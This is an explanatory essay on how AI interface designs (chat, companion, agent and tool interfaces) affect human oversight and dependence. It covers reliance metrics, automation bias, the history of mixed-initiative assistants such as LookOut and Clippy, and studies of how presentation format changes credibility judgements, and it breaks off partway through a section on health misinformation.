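# How the design of AI interfaces affects human oversight and dependence

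## What an interface decides and how reliance on AI is measured

An AI system's interface is everything through which a person gives it work and gets results back, including the text box, the buttons, the record of finished steps, and the points at which the system stops and waits. The same large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text) can run behind very different interfaces. Researchers have argued over interface design for decades. In the 1960s, advocates of augmentation wanted computers to expand what people could do and understand, and later work on mixed-initiative interaction let either the person or the system take the next step, depending on the situation. Systems can now do far more before anyone looks at the result, so the interface affects whether a user notices an error, whether she can still stop it, and, over months and years, how much she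 can do without the system.

### Planning a trip in four interfaces

The basic forms of interface, or paradigms, differ in who takes the next step, which parts of the work the user can see, and what the user must do to accept a result. Suppose a traveller wants to plan a four-day trip to Lisbon on a fixed budget.

In a chat interface, a user planning a trip types her request, the system answers, and nothing more happens until she writes again. She sees a finished itinerary in fluent prose, perhaps with a few links, but little of the fares and opening hours behind it. Accepting the itinerary takes no separate step, since she just reads it, believes it and books the flight outside the chat.

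A companion interface is also a chat, but the product presents it as a relationship with a character that has a persona, warmth and a memory. The character may start the conversation, and may mention an early flight the user complained about last year. If it suggests a travel plan, the user sees no more of the work behind it than in an ordinary chat, and can accept it just by going along with it. Rejecting the plan may feel more like disappointing a friend than dismissing a search result.

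With an agent interface, the user states a goal, and the system plans and acts. To book a flight, for example, it opens airline sites, compares fares, fills in forms and perhaps pays. The user can follow along in a trace, a record of plans, steps and screenshots, which may be much longer than they want to read. At some steps the agent stops at an approval prompt, where the user allows or refuses one action. The agent takes all other steps unless the user interrupts, so not responding counts as acceptance.

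In a tool interface, a traveler plans her trip with a map, a calendar and a list of flights that stay on the screen, and she takes nearly every step herself. AI suggests parts of the plan, such as a draft for Tuesday or a ranking of hotels, but only she adds them to the plan. She sees the alternatives next to the choice and can inspect, move or delete each part.

Real products mix these forms. A chat window can contain a clickable map, and most agents receive instructions and report results in a chat. The popular label "co-pilot" also refers to a mixture. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, describes a partner that converses fluidly and has some agency but stays under the pilot's direction. The four names fit parts of a product better than whole products, and an experiment comparing "chat" with "tool" always tests only one version of each.

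### Oversight and dependence

Oversight is a person's ability to notice what an AI system does wrong and to correct or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also define it in terms of monitoring and intervening. They add that a person can intervene only if she understands that action is needed and has enough control to act. An interface can fail to support either condition. A chat assistant that recommends a hotel leaves the traveller free to reject it but may give her no reason to. An agent that books the trip for her might clearly show the wrong date in its trace, but only two seconds before the payment goes through, which leaves her too little time to stop it.

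Their framework is designed for oversight by trained, designated people. With agents, the job usually falls to whoever is using the system, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight has become harder with each generation of systems. A classifier produced one prediction to check, whereas a chatbot produces open-ended text that often has no single correct version to check against. An agent also takes intermediate actions faster than a person can review them, while the user is trying to do her own task.

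Dependence, by contrast, is a lasting loss of the ability or the wish to manage without the system, whether in skill or in emotional life. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates failures of judgment in single instances from a pattern of substituting the system for one's own judgment and learning. Each can contribute to the other, but each can also arise alone. A traveller who books the wrong date because a chatbot gave it to her has made one bad decision, while one who after some years cannot face planning a trip unaided has become dependent, even if every itinerary was perfect. The two should therefore be measured separately. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes a separate scale for dependency on generative AI, which its developers tested in six studies with 1,333 participants, and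 advises against combining it with scores for reliance or trust.

### Overreliance, underreliance and discernment

Measuring reliance on AI requires measuring overreliance, underreliance and discernment. Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Discernment is how well a person tells correct outputs from wrong ones, as distinct from how readily they accept outputs in general.

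An AI system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. The user accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Her underreliance is 4 in 80, or 5%, and her overreliance is 14 in 20, or 70%. The designer then adds friction, such as a screen that makes her confirm each answer before using it. Now she accepts 64 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones.

| | Without friction | With friction |
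|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Underreliance | 5% | 20% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 40% |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Criterion (c) | −1.08 | −0.29 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions on uncertain evidence. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed using it for the oversight of AI. In this theory, each answer gives the user an impression of how sound it is. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the impressions of right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves, and the user accepts any answer whose impression is above some cut-off. Discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At zero, the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones; *Theoretical,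 Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) makes this point for detectors of any kind.

The measure d′ is z(share of right answers the user accepted) minus z(share of wrong answers she accepted). The function z gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, below which a given share of the area lies. Half the area lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. For the user without friction, d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.70) = 1.64 − 0.52, or about 1.12. With friction, it is z(0.80) − z(0.40) = 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.09. The criterion c, which locates the cut-off, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. A negative c means the user leans towards accepting answers.

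So overreliance fell from 70% to 40% because the user became more cautious, while her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discernment) hardly changed. She rejected six more wrong answers, but also twelve more right ones. If the task is a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, so her correct decisions fall from 82 to 76 in 100. She would have made 80 by accepting every answer. That trade-off may still be worthwhile when a wrong answer means a wrong drug dose, but not when she is choosing a restaurant. An evaluation that reported only overreliance would show success in both cases.

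Real interfaces produce the same pattern, sometimes in the opposite direction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI model that was right on 75% of the listings. The plainest version showed only a verdict. The richest added separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, with an explanation for each. With the richest version, participants followed right advice more often than with the plainest (77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, compared with 43.8%). By the formula above, these pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.31 for the plainest version and 0.38 for the richest, both very low. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, mainly because the advice was usually right and people took more of it. Accepting every verdict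 would have scored 75%. Participants also treated agreement between the photographs and the specifications as a reason to accept the advice, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct.

An AI recommendation can change how much evidence people require before answering yes, even when it doesn't change their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles in which they had to decide whether a certain theme was present. Interfaces that recommended an answer lowered this evidence threshold. An interface that only helped people explore the evidence left the threshold close to that of people without AI, but decisions took 48.5 seconds each, compared with 28.9 with a bare recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′, which here measures skill at the puzzle rather than at judging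 the AI, differed significantly between the designs. Participants who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge didn't affect the threshold.

People can also lean towards keeping their own judgment. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on matters from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When right advice contradicted people's own judgment, they switched to it only 34% of the time, and when wrong advice did, they kept their judgment 80% of the time. They were more stubborn than credulous, and weak at telling right advice from wrong. People who are better at resisting bad advice can also be worse at using good advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports an art task in which participants who did better on the five trials with misleading advice tended to do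 worse on the 19 with correct advice (a correlation of −0.42).

### Why trust ratings do not settle the matter

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, but trust is an attitude and is only loosely linked to the act of relying on the system. A hurried traveller may use an itinerary she distrusts because checking it takes more time than she has, and another may trust the system and check anyway. A trust score also describes the system as a whole, whereas discernment depends on treating one answer differently from the next. Two users with the same high trust score could have d′ values of 0 and 2. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that in earlier studies people's general propensity to trust did not predict how they relied on AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* reports that some short questionnaires predict the intention to rely, but a high or low score alone cannot establish that a user has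 good judgment.

Confidence ratings have a similar weakness. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a silent defect, one that the visible checks did not catch. For 34 of the 43 silent defects that participants missed and rated (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking people what they did seems more useful than asking how sure they are. When participants rated how thoroughly they had checked, the average was 4.14 where they had caught the defect and 3.49 where they had missed it.

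Behavioural measures also have problems. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed standard. Ten scored final decisions, much like the example above, which cannot distinguish a user who took the AI's advice from one who would have chosen the same hotel anyway. Another ten recorded the user's answer before showing the advice, and counted only the cases where the two differed. They measured how often users who were wrong switched to right advice, and how often users who were right rejected wrong advice. This method better isolates the effect of the advice, but hardly any chat window or agent makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used lay participants, often on tasks outside their expertise.

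*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several definitions of "excessive" reliance, and two of them give opposite results for the invented user. Under one, reliance is excessive when acceptance exceeds accuracy. She accepts 90 answers from a system that is right 80 times, so hers is excessive. Under the other, reliance is excessive when a user accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, which she does not do. Because definitions differ, results from different experiments can be compared only where the underlying counts are available.

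### Automation bias, vigilance and Bainbridge's ironies

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that result: people act on wrong advice, or they fail to act because no advice prompted them to. The acceptance rates above measure only the first kind, because if the trip planner never mentions that a passport is about to expire, the user has no advice to accept or reject.

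The effect can be very large. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had simulated the AI, so the figures show how doctors respond to supposed machine advice and are weak evidence about any deployed product. The initial run of ten correct suggestions probably explains part of why these radiologists differed from the stubborn decision-makers in Berger's datasets.

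Rare errors are also hard to watch for. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. More reliable systems make this worse, since each correct result gives people another reason to stop looking. Attention may fade quickly. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task lay in between. Eleven tasks from six people are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and across all task orders an earlier visible failure made no difference.

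Bainbridge wrote about the control rooms of industrial plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and to take over when it fails. People monitor badly, and forcing them to pay attention does not help much. Operators who must keep a log "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use, and knowledge of the process, which people acquire and retain only by working with it. It also requires a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment; operators of manual plants used to arrive up to half an hour early to build one. Operators take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need above-average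 skill despite having had little practice. Her deepest objection was that the computer is installed because it decides better than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether its decisions are right, which she called an impossible task.

The paper argues from experience and scattered studies and reports no experiment of its own. Later accidents are consistent with its argument. The opinion piece in Communications of the ACM describes China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985, when reliance on the autopilot during an engine failure contributed to the pilot's disorientation and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and argue that oversight degrades the overseer, though they describe the evidence for agents as still emerging. The situations also differ, since Bainbridge's operator watches dials that barely change, while the user of an agent faces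 more text than she can read. In both cases, errors are rare among many correct steps, and somebody else's work is harder to judge than one's own.

Several of Bainbridge's remedies are decisions about the interface. Bainbridge recommends that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or at least practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault without showing it hides the fault until it is beyond control. If a person must check the computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

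## The 1997 debate on tools and agents, and the LookOut assistant

Bainbridge's operators did whatever the designers had failed to automate. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had described such people 23 years earlier in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), writing that the men who remain in some highly automated systems are there "more to help than to be helped". He wanted a closer partnership, in which a person and a computer would work together on a problem before it was fully defined. His paper and a 1962 report by the engineer Douglas Engelbart are the founding texts of augmentation, and in both, the person takes the important steps. Once software could take some of those steps unasked, researchers had to work out when it should. In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a way to calculate the answer.

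### Augmentation in the 1960s

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider kept track of what he did in the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once they were drawn. He spent several more converting the results of six experiments on speech and noise to a common measure, after which the comparison he wanted took a few seconds. He was also embarrassed by how often he had chosen what to attempt according to whether the clerical work was feasible. Licklider admitted that his sample was inadequate, but the exercise suggested that computers should search, calculate and plot, while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results.

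Licklider also left people to handle very unlikely situations, a duty that Bainbridge later thought operators could not perform well. Licklider's human partner would be better prepared than her operators, because he takes part in the decisions along the way. But Licklider also observed that instructions to computers specify courses, whereas instructions to people specify goals, and that nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed route. He expected computers to accept goals too, in time. Agent interfaces now do, which weakens the human partner's advantage by removing many of the intermediate decisions that would have kept him informed. Licklider conceded the distant future to machines and guessed that people might have 15 years to use the partnership, or 10, or 500.

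Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their needs, and derive solutions. His example is an architect working at a screen about three feet on a side, with a computer called the "clerk". The architect enters a reference line, and an excavation appears in the hillside. He specifies a floor slab and walls, studies the result, and later moves the whole structure about five feet. When he checks for glare, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. This is a tool interface because the clerk never proposes a building.

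Engelbart treated a person and the language, artifacts and methods he is trained to use as one system, and he attributed any gain in intelligence to the whole system. Small changes to an artifact can therefore have large effects. He imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts, and argued that it would change how people think as they write, because they could write down ideas in any order and rearrange them later.

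This view makes dependence harder to define. If the unit of analysis is the person with her tools, a loss of unaided skill seems harmless while the tools remain available. But Engelbart also said augmentation should increase comprehension, so a system that gave users solutions they did not understand would meet only part of his definition.

### Direct manipulation against software agents

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the two kinds of interface at conferences in January and March 1997. Excerpts from the debates, published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), show a narrower disagreement than the title suggests.

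Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for systems in which people point at visible objects, act in quick, small, reversible steps and see the result at once. One of his demonstrations, FilmFinder, showed 1,500 films as coloured dots arranged by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to remove films that were too long or too old, and when fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared.

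His best argument came from a similar display of 4,700 young offenders, which plotted their ages against the number of days until a decision on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and many dots lay above that limit. The display also showed odd yellow lines, which his team took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found a group of drug arrests from one county, all brought in on the same day and given treatment plans at the same time. Nobody had thought to look for this, so Shneiderman doubted that anybody could have programmed an agent to find it. That doubt is less convincing now, since current AI systems can search for patterns that nobody specified. But his display still has an advantage, because it shows the ordinary cases that a person needs for comparison to notice an anomaly. A short report of average delays would have hidden the yellow lines.

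Shneiderman cared most about responsibility. He argued that people who understand a display and feel in control of it will take responsibility for what they do with it, whereas talk of intelligent agents encourages them to blame the computer. He gave a small example in a note added to the published debate. A colleague who photographed the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera didn't know that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, and almost all the pictures were unusable. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, the photographer for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback.

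Maes thought computing had outgrown this kind of control. Twenty years earlier, the files on a computer stayed where its one user had put them. The Web had no such order and changed constantly, and its users had little training and more and more to keep track of. She argued that past some point, people have to delegate. Her software agents learned a user's preferences, kept running while the user did other things, and took initiative. One of them, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A user could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and keep the price high until two months were nearly over.

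Maes's best argument was that she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if she had a perfect interface for doing so, of the kind Shneiderman wanted. She accepted that she would therefore never learn about cars, and did not mind as long as she could call a mechanic. Few defenders of agents have accepted dependence so openly. The argument works best where help stays available and mistakes do little harm. Maes worked on applications of that kind, where an error might mean an uninteresting web page, because she thought it very hard to build agents that are always right. Mistakes matter more when an agent pays for flights. The user of an agent also may not discover an error for months, whereas a driver finds out fairly soon whether the car runs.

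By the end, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on a good deal. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation, and said users must be able to understand and bypass an agent, and must never feel out of control. Shneiderman said her slide on understanding and control might have been his own, and accepted adaptive software "below the table" if the visible interface stayed predictable. Both thought the most successful agents had no cartoon character. Maes proposed a version of FilmFinder with an agent that would highlight films the user might like. Neither presented a controlled comparison of the two approaches, and Shneiderman closed by asking the field to run studies with real users on real tasks.

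### How LookOut handled an email

Horvitz wanted to combine the two approaches. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out twelve principles, most of which address the problem that software often guesses wrongly what people want. A system should take account of its uncertainty, act at the right time, ask questions when the benefit justifies the interruption, and be easy to start and dismiss. If it is unsure, it should do less and do it correctly. The first, more basic principle is that automation must offer real value over what users could achieve by direct manipulation.

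His example was LookOut, a program that ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. The developers had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half relevant to a calendar and half not. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked her whether to act, or acted without asking.

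If LookOut went ahead, it searched the message for a date and time. It worked out relative dates from the day the message was sent, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's message meant today. It then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could edit and save. When it found no definite time, it showed the most likely week and left the user to complete the appointment. Even a wrong guess usually put the user near the right part of the calendar.

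Horvitz's team measured how long people looked at messages before they turned to scheduling, and found that the delay rose with the length of the message and then levelled off. LookOut used this pattern to decide how long to wait before offering help. In one mode, an animated character asked its question aloud and accepted answers such as "sure" or "go away". If the user said nothing, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, sooner if the user probably didn't want help. Users could also start LookOut themselves from an icon, and it kept learning from which messages they scheduled.

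### When to act, ask or do nothing

The choice between acting and not acting follows from expected utility. Let p be the probability that the user has the goal G, here scheduling something. The user either has the goal or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't, so there are four outcomes. Each has a utility u, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for the user. To get the expected utility of an option, one weights its two outcomes by their probabilities:

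Acting: p × u(act, G) + (1 − p) × u(act, not G)

Not acting: p × u(no act, G) + (1 − p) × u(no act, not G)

Acting is better when the first sum is larger. With the terms in p on one side and those in 1 − p on the other, the condition becomes:

p × [u(act, G) − u(no act, G)] > (1 − p) × [u(no act, not G) − u(act, not G)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of acting when the user wants it, and the bracket on the right is the cost of acting when she doesn't. Both are normally positive. Solving for p gives the threshold above which the system should act:

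p* = [u(no act, not G) − u(act, not G)] / {[u(no act, not G) − u(act, not G)] + [u(act, G) − u(no act, G)]}

In words, p* is the utility lost by acting when action is unwanted, divided by the sum of that loss and the utility gained by acting when it is wanted. The utilities in this table are invented for illustration. The last three columns give the expected utility of each option at three probabilities.

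| Option | User has the goal | User does not | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Without the option to ask, the loss from an unwanted action is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 and the gain from a wanted one is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The threshold is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57, so the system should open a calendar only when the estimated probability that the user wants it is above 0.57.

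Asking is a middle option. An unwanted question bothers the user less than an unwanted calendar window, and a question before help she did want delays her only a moment. The same formula, applied to each neighbouring pair of options, gives two thresholds for the probability that she wants help. Asking beats doing nothing above 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33, and acting beats asking above 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. So the system does nothing below 0.33, asks from 0.33 to 0.75, and acts above 0.75. The option to ask keeps the system from acting on a weak guess between 0.57 and 0.75, but it also makes the system interrupt her between 0.33 and 0.57, where it would otherwise have done nothing.

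The thresholds depend on the situation. On a larger screen, an unwanted window covers less of the user's work. If that raises the utility of unwanted action from 0 to 0.4, the simple threshold for acting without asking falls from 0.57 to 0.40. If the user is instead in a hurry and missing help hurts more, so that the utility of doing nothing when she wants help drops from 0.4 to 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.50. Deep concentration on another task raises it. In signal detection theory, p* is the system's cut-off, and only a better classifier can reduce unwanted and missed offers at the same time.

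### Known utilities and a user who reads the question

The rule assumes the utilities are known. LookOut came with default values, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Most people would probably struggle to rate an unwanted calendar window on a scale from zero to one. A threshold is easier to choose, but it implies the same judgment. A user who has LookOut either act or do nothing, and sets the threshold at 0.9, is treating an unwanted action as nine times as bad as a wanted one is good. The rule also needs accurate probabilities. If the classifier assigns 0.8 to messages that lead to an appointment only half the time, LookOut acts when it should have asked.

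The utilities for asking also assume that the user reads the question and gives a considered answer. Suppose she says yes without reading, as people who face many approval prompts may do. A question about something she didn't want then leads to the unwanted action, so its utility drops from 0.6 to 0. At p = 0.4 the system still asks, because it calculates an expected utility of 0.68, but the true figure is 0.32, half of the 0.64 for doing nothing. If she reads some questions and approves the rest unread, asking is never the best option with these numbers, whatever the value of p, unless she reads more than about 44% of them. A user who dismisses every question unread also makes asking pointless, because she never gets the help she wanted.

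Careless answers to LookOut's questions did fairly little harm, since the user still had to save the appointment. If she said yes without thinking, LookOut opened an unnecessary window. Answering that way does more harm when an agent is about to send money, and the question may be the user's last chance to stop it.

### What the Office Assistant left out

By then, Microsoft had shipped a much better-known assistant, the Office Assistant, whose paperclip character was known as Clippy. It appeared with Office 97 in January 1997, the month of the first Shneiderman–Maes debate, and came from Lumière, a research project that Horvitz and colleagues had begun in 1993.

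*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes early studies in which experts played the part of the software. They watched users' screens from another room and typed advice as the users worked on spreadsheet tasks in Excel. The experts could often infer users' goals, but usually with much uncertainty, and poor advice was harmful. Users took the advice seriously even though they knew the help system was experimental. They would start trying out a feature unrelated to their problem, and the experts would take this as proof that they had guessed right and give more bad advice. The paper gives no counts, but the pattern matters for LookOut's rule because bad advice can do much more harm than an interruption, and a system that learns from what users do may treat a user it has misled as one it has helped.

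Over time the experts gave less advice and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). The Lumière prototype for Excel was similarly cautious. It covered about 40 problems and used a Bayesian network to estimate how probable various needs were, given what the user did. The evidence included searching through several menus, pausing suddenly, or undoing an action. When the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold she had set, a small window appeared. It included a "volume control" for the threshold and disappeared with a brief apology if she ignored it. The system did not offer the same help again until its estimate of her most likely need changed.

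The Office Assistant covered far more user goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each application, but was simpler in most other respects. It kept no lasting profile of users and didn't estimate their skill. It used only a few recent actions, without rich combinations of events over time, and when users typed a question, it didn't take their recent actions into account. Microsoft also left out the mechanism that offered help according to the likelihood that users needed it, and the Bayesian part of the product gave help only when users asked.

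But *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz's own account, explains that the character still appeared uninvited because the Office team added a relatively simple rule-based system to offer tips. The product therefore interrupted users without first estimating what they needed, although it did make that estimate when they asked for help. The researchers worried that the tips would distract people, and hoped that later versions would use their probabilistic method and windows that users did not have to dismiss.

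This account comes from the people whose design Microsoft dropped, and they report no test comparing the full prototype with the product. Microsoft put more than 25,000 hours of usability studies into Office 97, so a simple lack of testing was not the cause. A user-set threshold and a visible volume control would plausibly have kept the paperclip from appearing to many people who didn't want it, but we don't know whether they would have liked the prototype over months of use.

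### Shared representations and recent proactive assistants

Horvitz's rule covers when a system should step in. Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, worked on what the help should look like. In slides from his talk *Agency + Automation*, Heer (2018) listed the dangers of automation, including a loss of critical engagement and expertise, alongside the weaknesses of user control, including mistakes, bias and too much weight on local information. In the abstract, he argues that focusing on full automation gives up a promising kind of design, in which computation enriches people's intellectual work without replacing it.

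The main design principle of his 2019 paper "Agency plus automation", according to Andy Matuschak's notes, is a shared representation. People and software express possible actions in the same form, so that either can create them, the person can adapt them, and the system can interpret what the person does. In a travel planner, an AI-suggested museum visit would be an ordinary calendar entry, which the traveller could drag to Wednesday, and the system could take the move into account. LookOut's editable appointment was an early version of this. Shared representations can also lower the threshold for offering help, because an unwanted suggestion does less harm if the user can easily ignore or delete it, so the system can act on weaker evidence.

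Language models have made proactive help much easier to build, but users' complaints have changed less. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) tested PEARL, an assistant for people playing a game, and reports that four of ten participants named its uninvited interruptions as a drawback. The paper compares the problem to Clippy. One participant complained of getting feedback on every update before they had finished making changes. Participants rarely objected to the content, and several liked the same kind of explanation when they had asked for it. PEARL may have offered the help they needed at the wrong time.

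Asking a question does not always solve the problem either. In a study with 20 participants, *ProAgent* (2025) found that people preferred concrete information, such as arrival times or price comparisons, to generic questions about whether they needed help. They often found such questions an unnecessary interruption. If an unwanted question is nearly as annoying as an unwanted action, the range in which asking is best shrinks. With the other utilities in the table unchanged, that range disappears once the utility of an unwanted question falls below about 0.27. LookOut's questions at least named the calendar or the appointment, so they were more specific than a general offer of help.

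There are still reasons for an assistant to offer help unasked. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) cites a review which found that students often fail to ask for help when they need it. It also describes a programming assistant that decided when to interject and raised productivity compared with one that waited, though users preferred it only when the interjections were limited and spaced out. Control over timing seems to help. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), participants reported similar levels of control whether help came at the press of a button or on a timer. Those with the timer could choose how often the AI stepped in and how many steps it took. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) proposes that unrequested help can feel like a threat to users' self-image and so put them off using AI, which recalls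 Shneiderman's worry that agents would take away users' sense of accomplishment.

In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) reused Lumière's method. Fourteen people explored a public dashboard on fatal police use of force in the United States while a hidden researcher, posing as an AI assistant, watched their screens, listened to them think aloud and decided when to help. When one participant read 35% as 70%, the researcher corrected it. Participants took up 38 of the 70 unrequested interventions (54%). Uptake is a rough measure, and the study did not set out to judge whether each intervention was appropriate, but even a human who could see the screen and hear participants' thoughts often misjudged what help they would welcome. When participants did not take up the help, it was often a familiar kind that the researcher had offered at the wrong time, or should have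 offered as a question or withheld.

The team then built SpotMe, a browser extension that can use the screen, speech and clicks, and chooses between silence, a question and direct help, the same three options as LookOut. Users can set separately what it perceives and how far it may step in. They can also review some of the times it held back. LookOut's manual mode offered a simple form of this, since a red check mark could appear whenever the program would otherwise have acted. In a study with 16 participants, Khan and colleagues found that people could leave all of SpotMe's perception on while limiting it to questions or silence. The record of withheld help let them see silence as a decision and disagree with it. Some participants also began to click, highlight and speak differently so that SpotMe could interpret them better. The sessions were staged on a researcher's computer, so they do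 not establish which settings people would keep in daily use.

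## The same information in a chat window, an article and a search page

LookOut and the Office Assistant annoyed people by offering help they had not asked for. A chatbot usually waits for a question, so its timing matters less. But its errors could be harder to notice, because it replies as if in conversation or because it gives one answer where a search page lists many sources. Researchers can test the effect of the conversational form by presenting the same words in different formats.

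### Identical text from ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people. Participants received short answers on topics such as appendicitis, the sinking of the Titanic and what to do on meeting a wolf. One group read them as static encyclopedia entries, another watched a recording of a chatbot typing them out, and a third watched a video of a voice assistant reading them aloud. Half of the answers were accurate, and the rest contained errors of fact or logic, such as advice to make loud noises so that the wolf would not notice you. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was.

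Discernment is the gap between the ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers. In both experiments it was larger for static text than for the voice assistant, whose listeners could not reread the answers. The evidence that static text also did better than the typed chatbot is weaker. In the first experiment, with 556 people, discernment did not differ clearly between the two (p = 0.21, so a difference at least this large would appear about one time in five if the format had no effect). In the second, with 666 people, it was larger for static text (p = 0.03). According to the paper's abstract, people detected errors better in static text than with either agent, but the first experiment did not clearly show this for the chatbot. The effects were small, with the interaction between format and accuracy accounting for 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained.

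Brand names made no difference in the second experiment, where half of the participants saw ChatGPT, Alexa or Wikipedia and the other half saw unbranded versions. Social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being, seems more relevant. In the first experiment it averaged 3.7 out of 7 for the typed chatbot and 2.5 for the encyclopedia, and people who felt more of it found the answers more credible. The researchers did not vary social presence separately, so this is a correlation. The analysis also covered only credibility in general, so social presence may help explain why people believe chat, but not why they miss its errors.

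The participants only watched, whereas real users choose their own questions and can challenge the answers. Anderl and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in real conversations, because the sense of presence may grow with use. This is plausible, but their study did not test it.

When the researchers asked people which sources they trusted in general, online encyclopedias came first, although the same people had found individual answers more credible when an agent delivered them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested the AI label more directly by showing 4,927 American adults identical text, presented either as AI-generated or as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the text less with the AI label, though this result did not hold up in one robustness check. The label probably reminds people of what they think of AI in general, whereas a conversational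 format affects them as they read a particular answer. If so, a general warning that chatbots make mistakes may do little to help a user spot a mistake in a particular answer.

### False health claims as an article, a chat and a forum post

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) found a clearer difference between formats. Each of the 405 participants read four short health texts in Polish, either all as online articles, all as ChatGPT conversations or all as forum posts. Two texts were true, according to a fact-checking service, and two were false. One false text promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of patients with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5.

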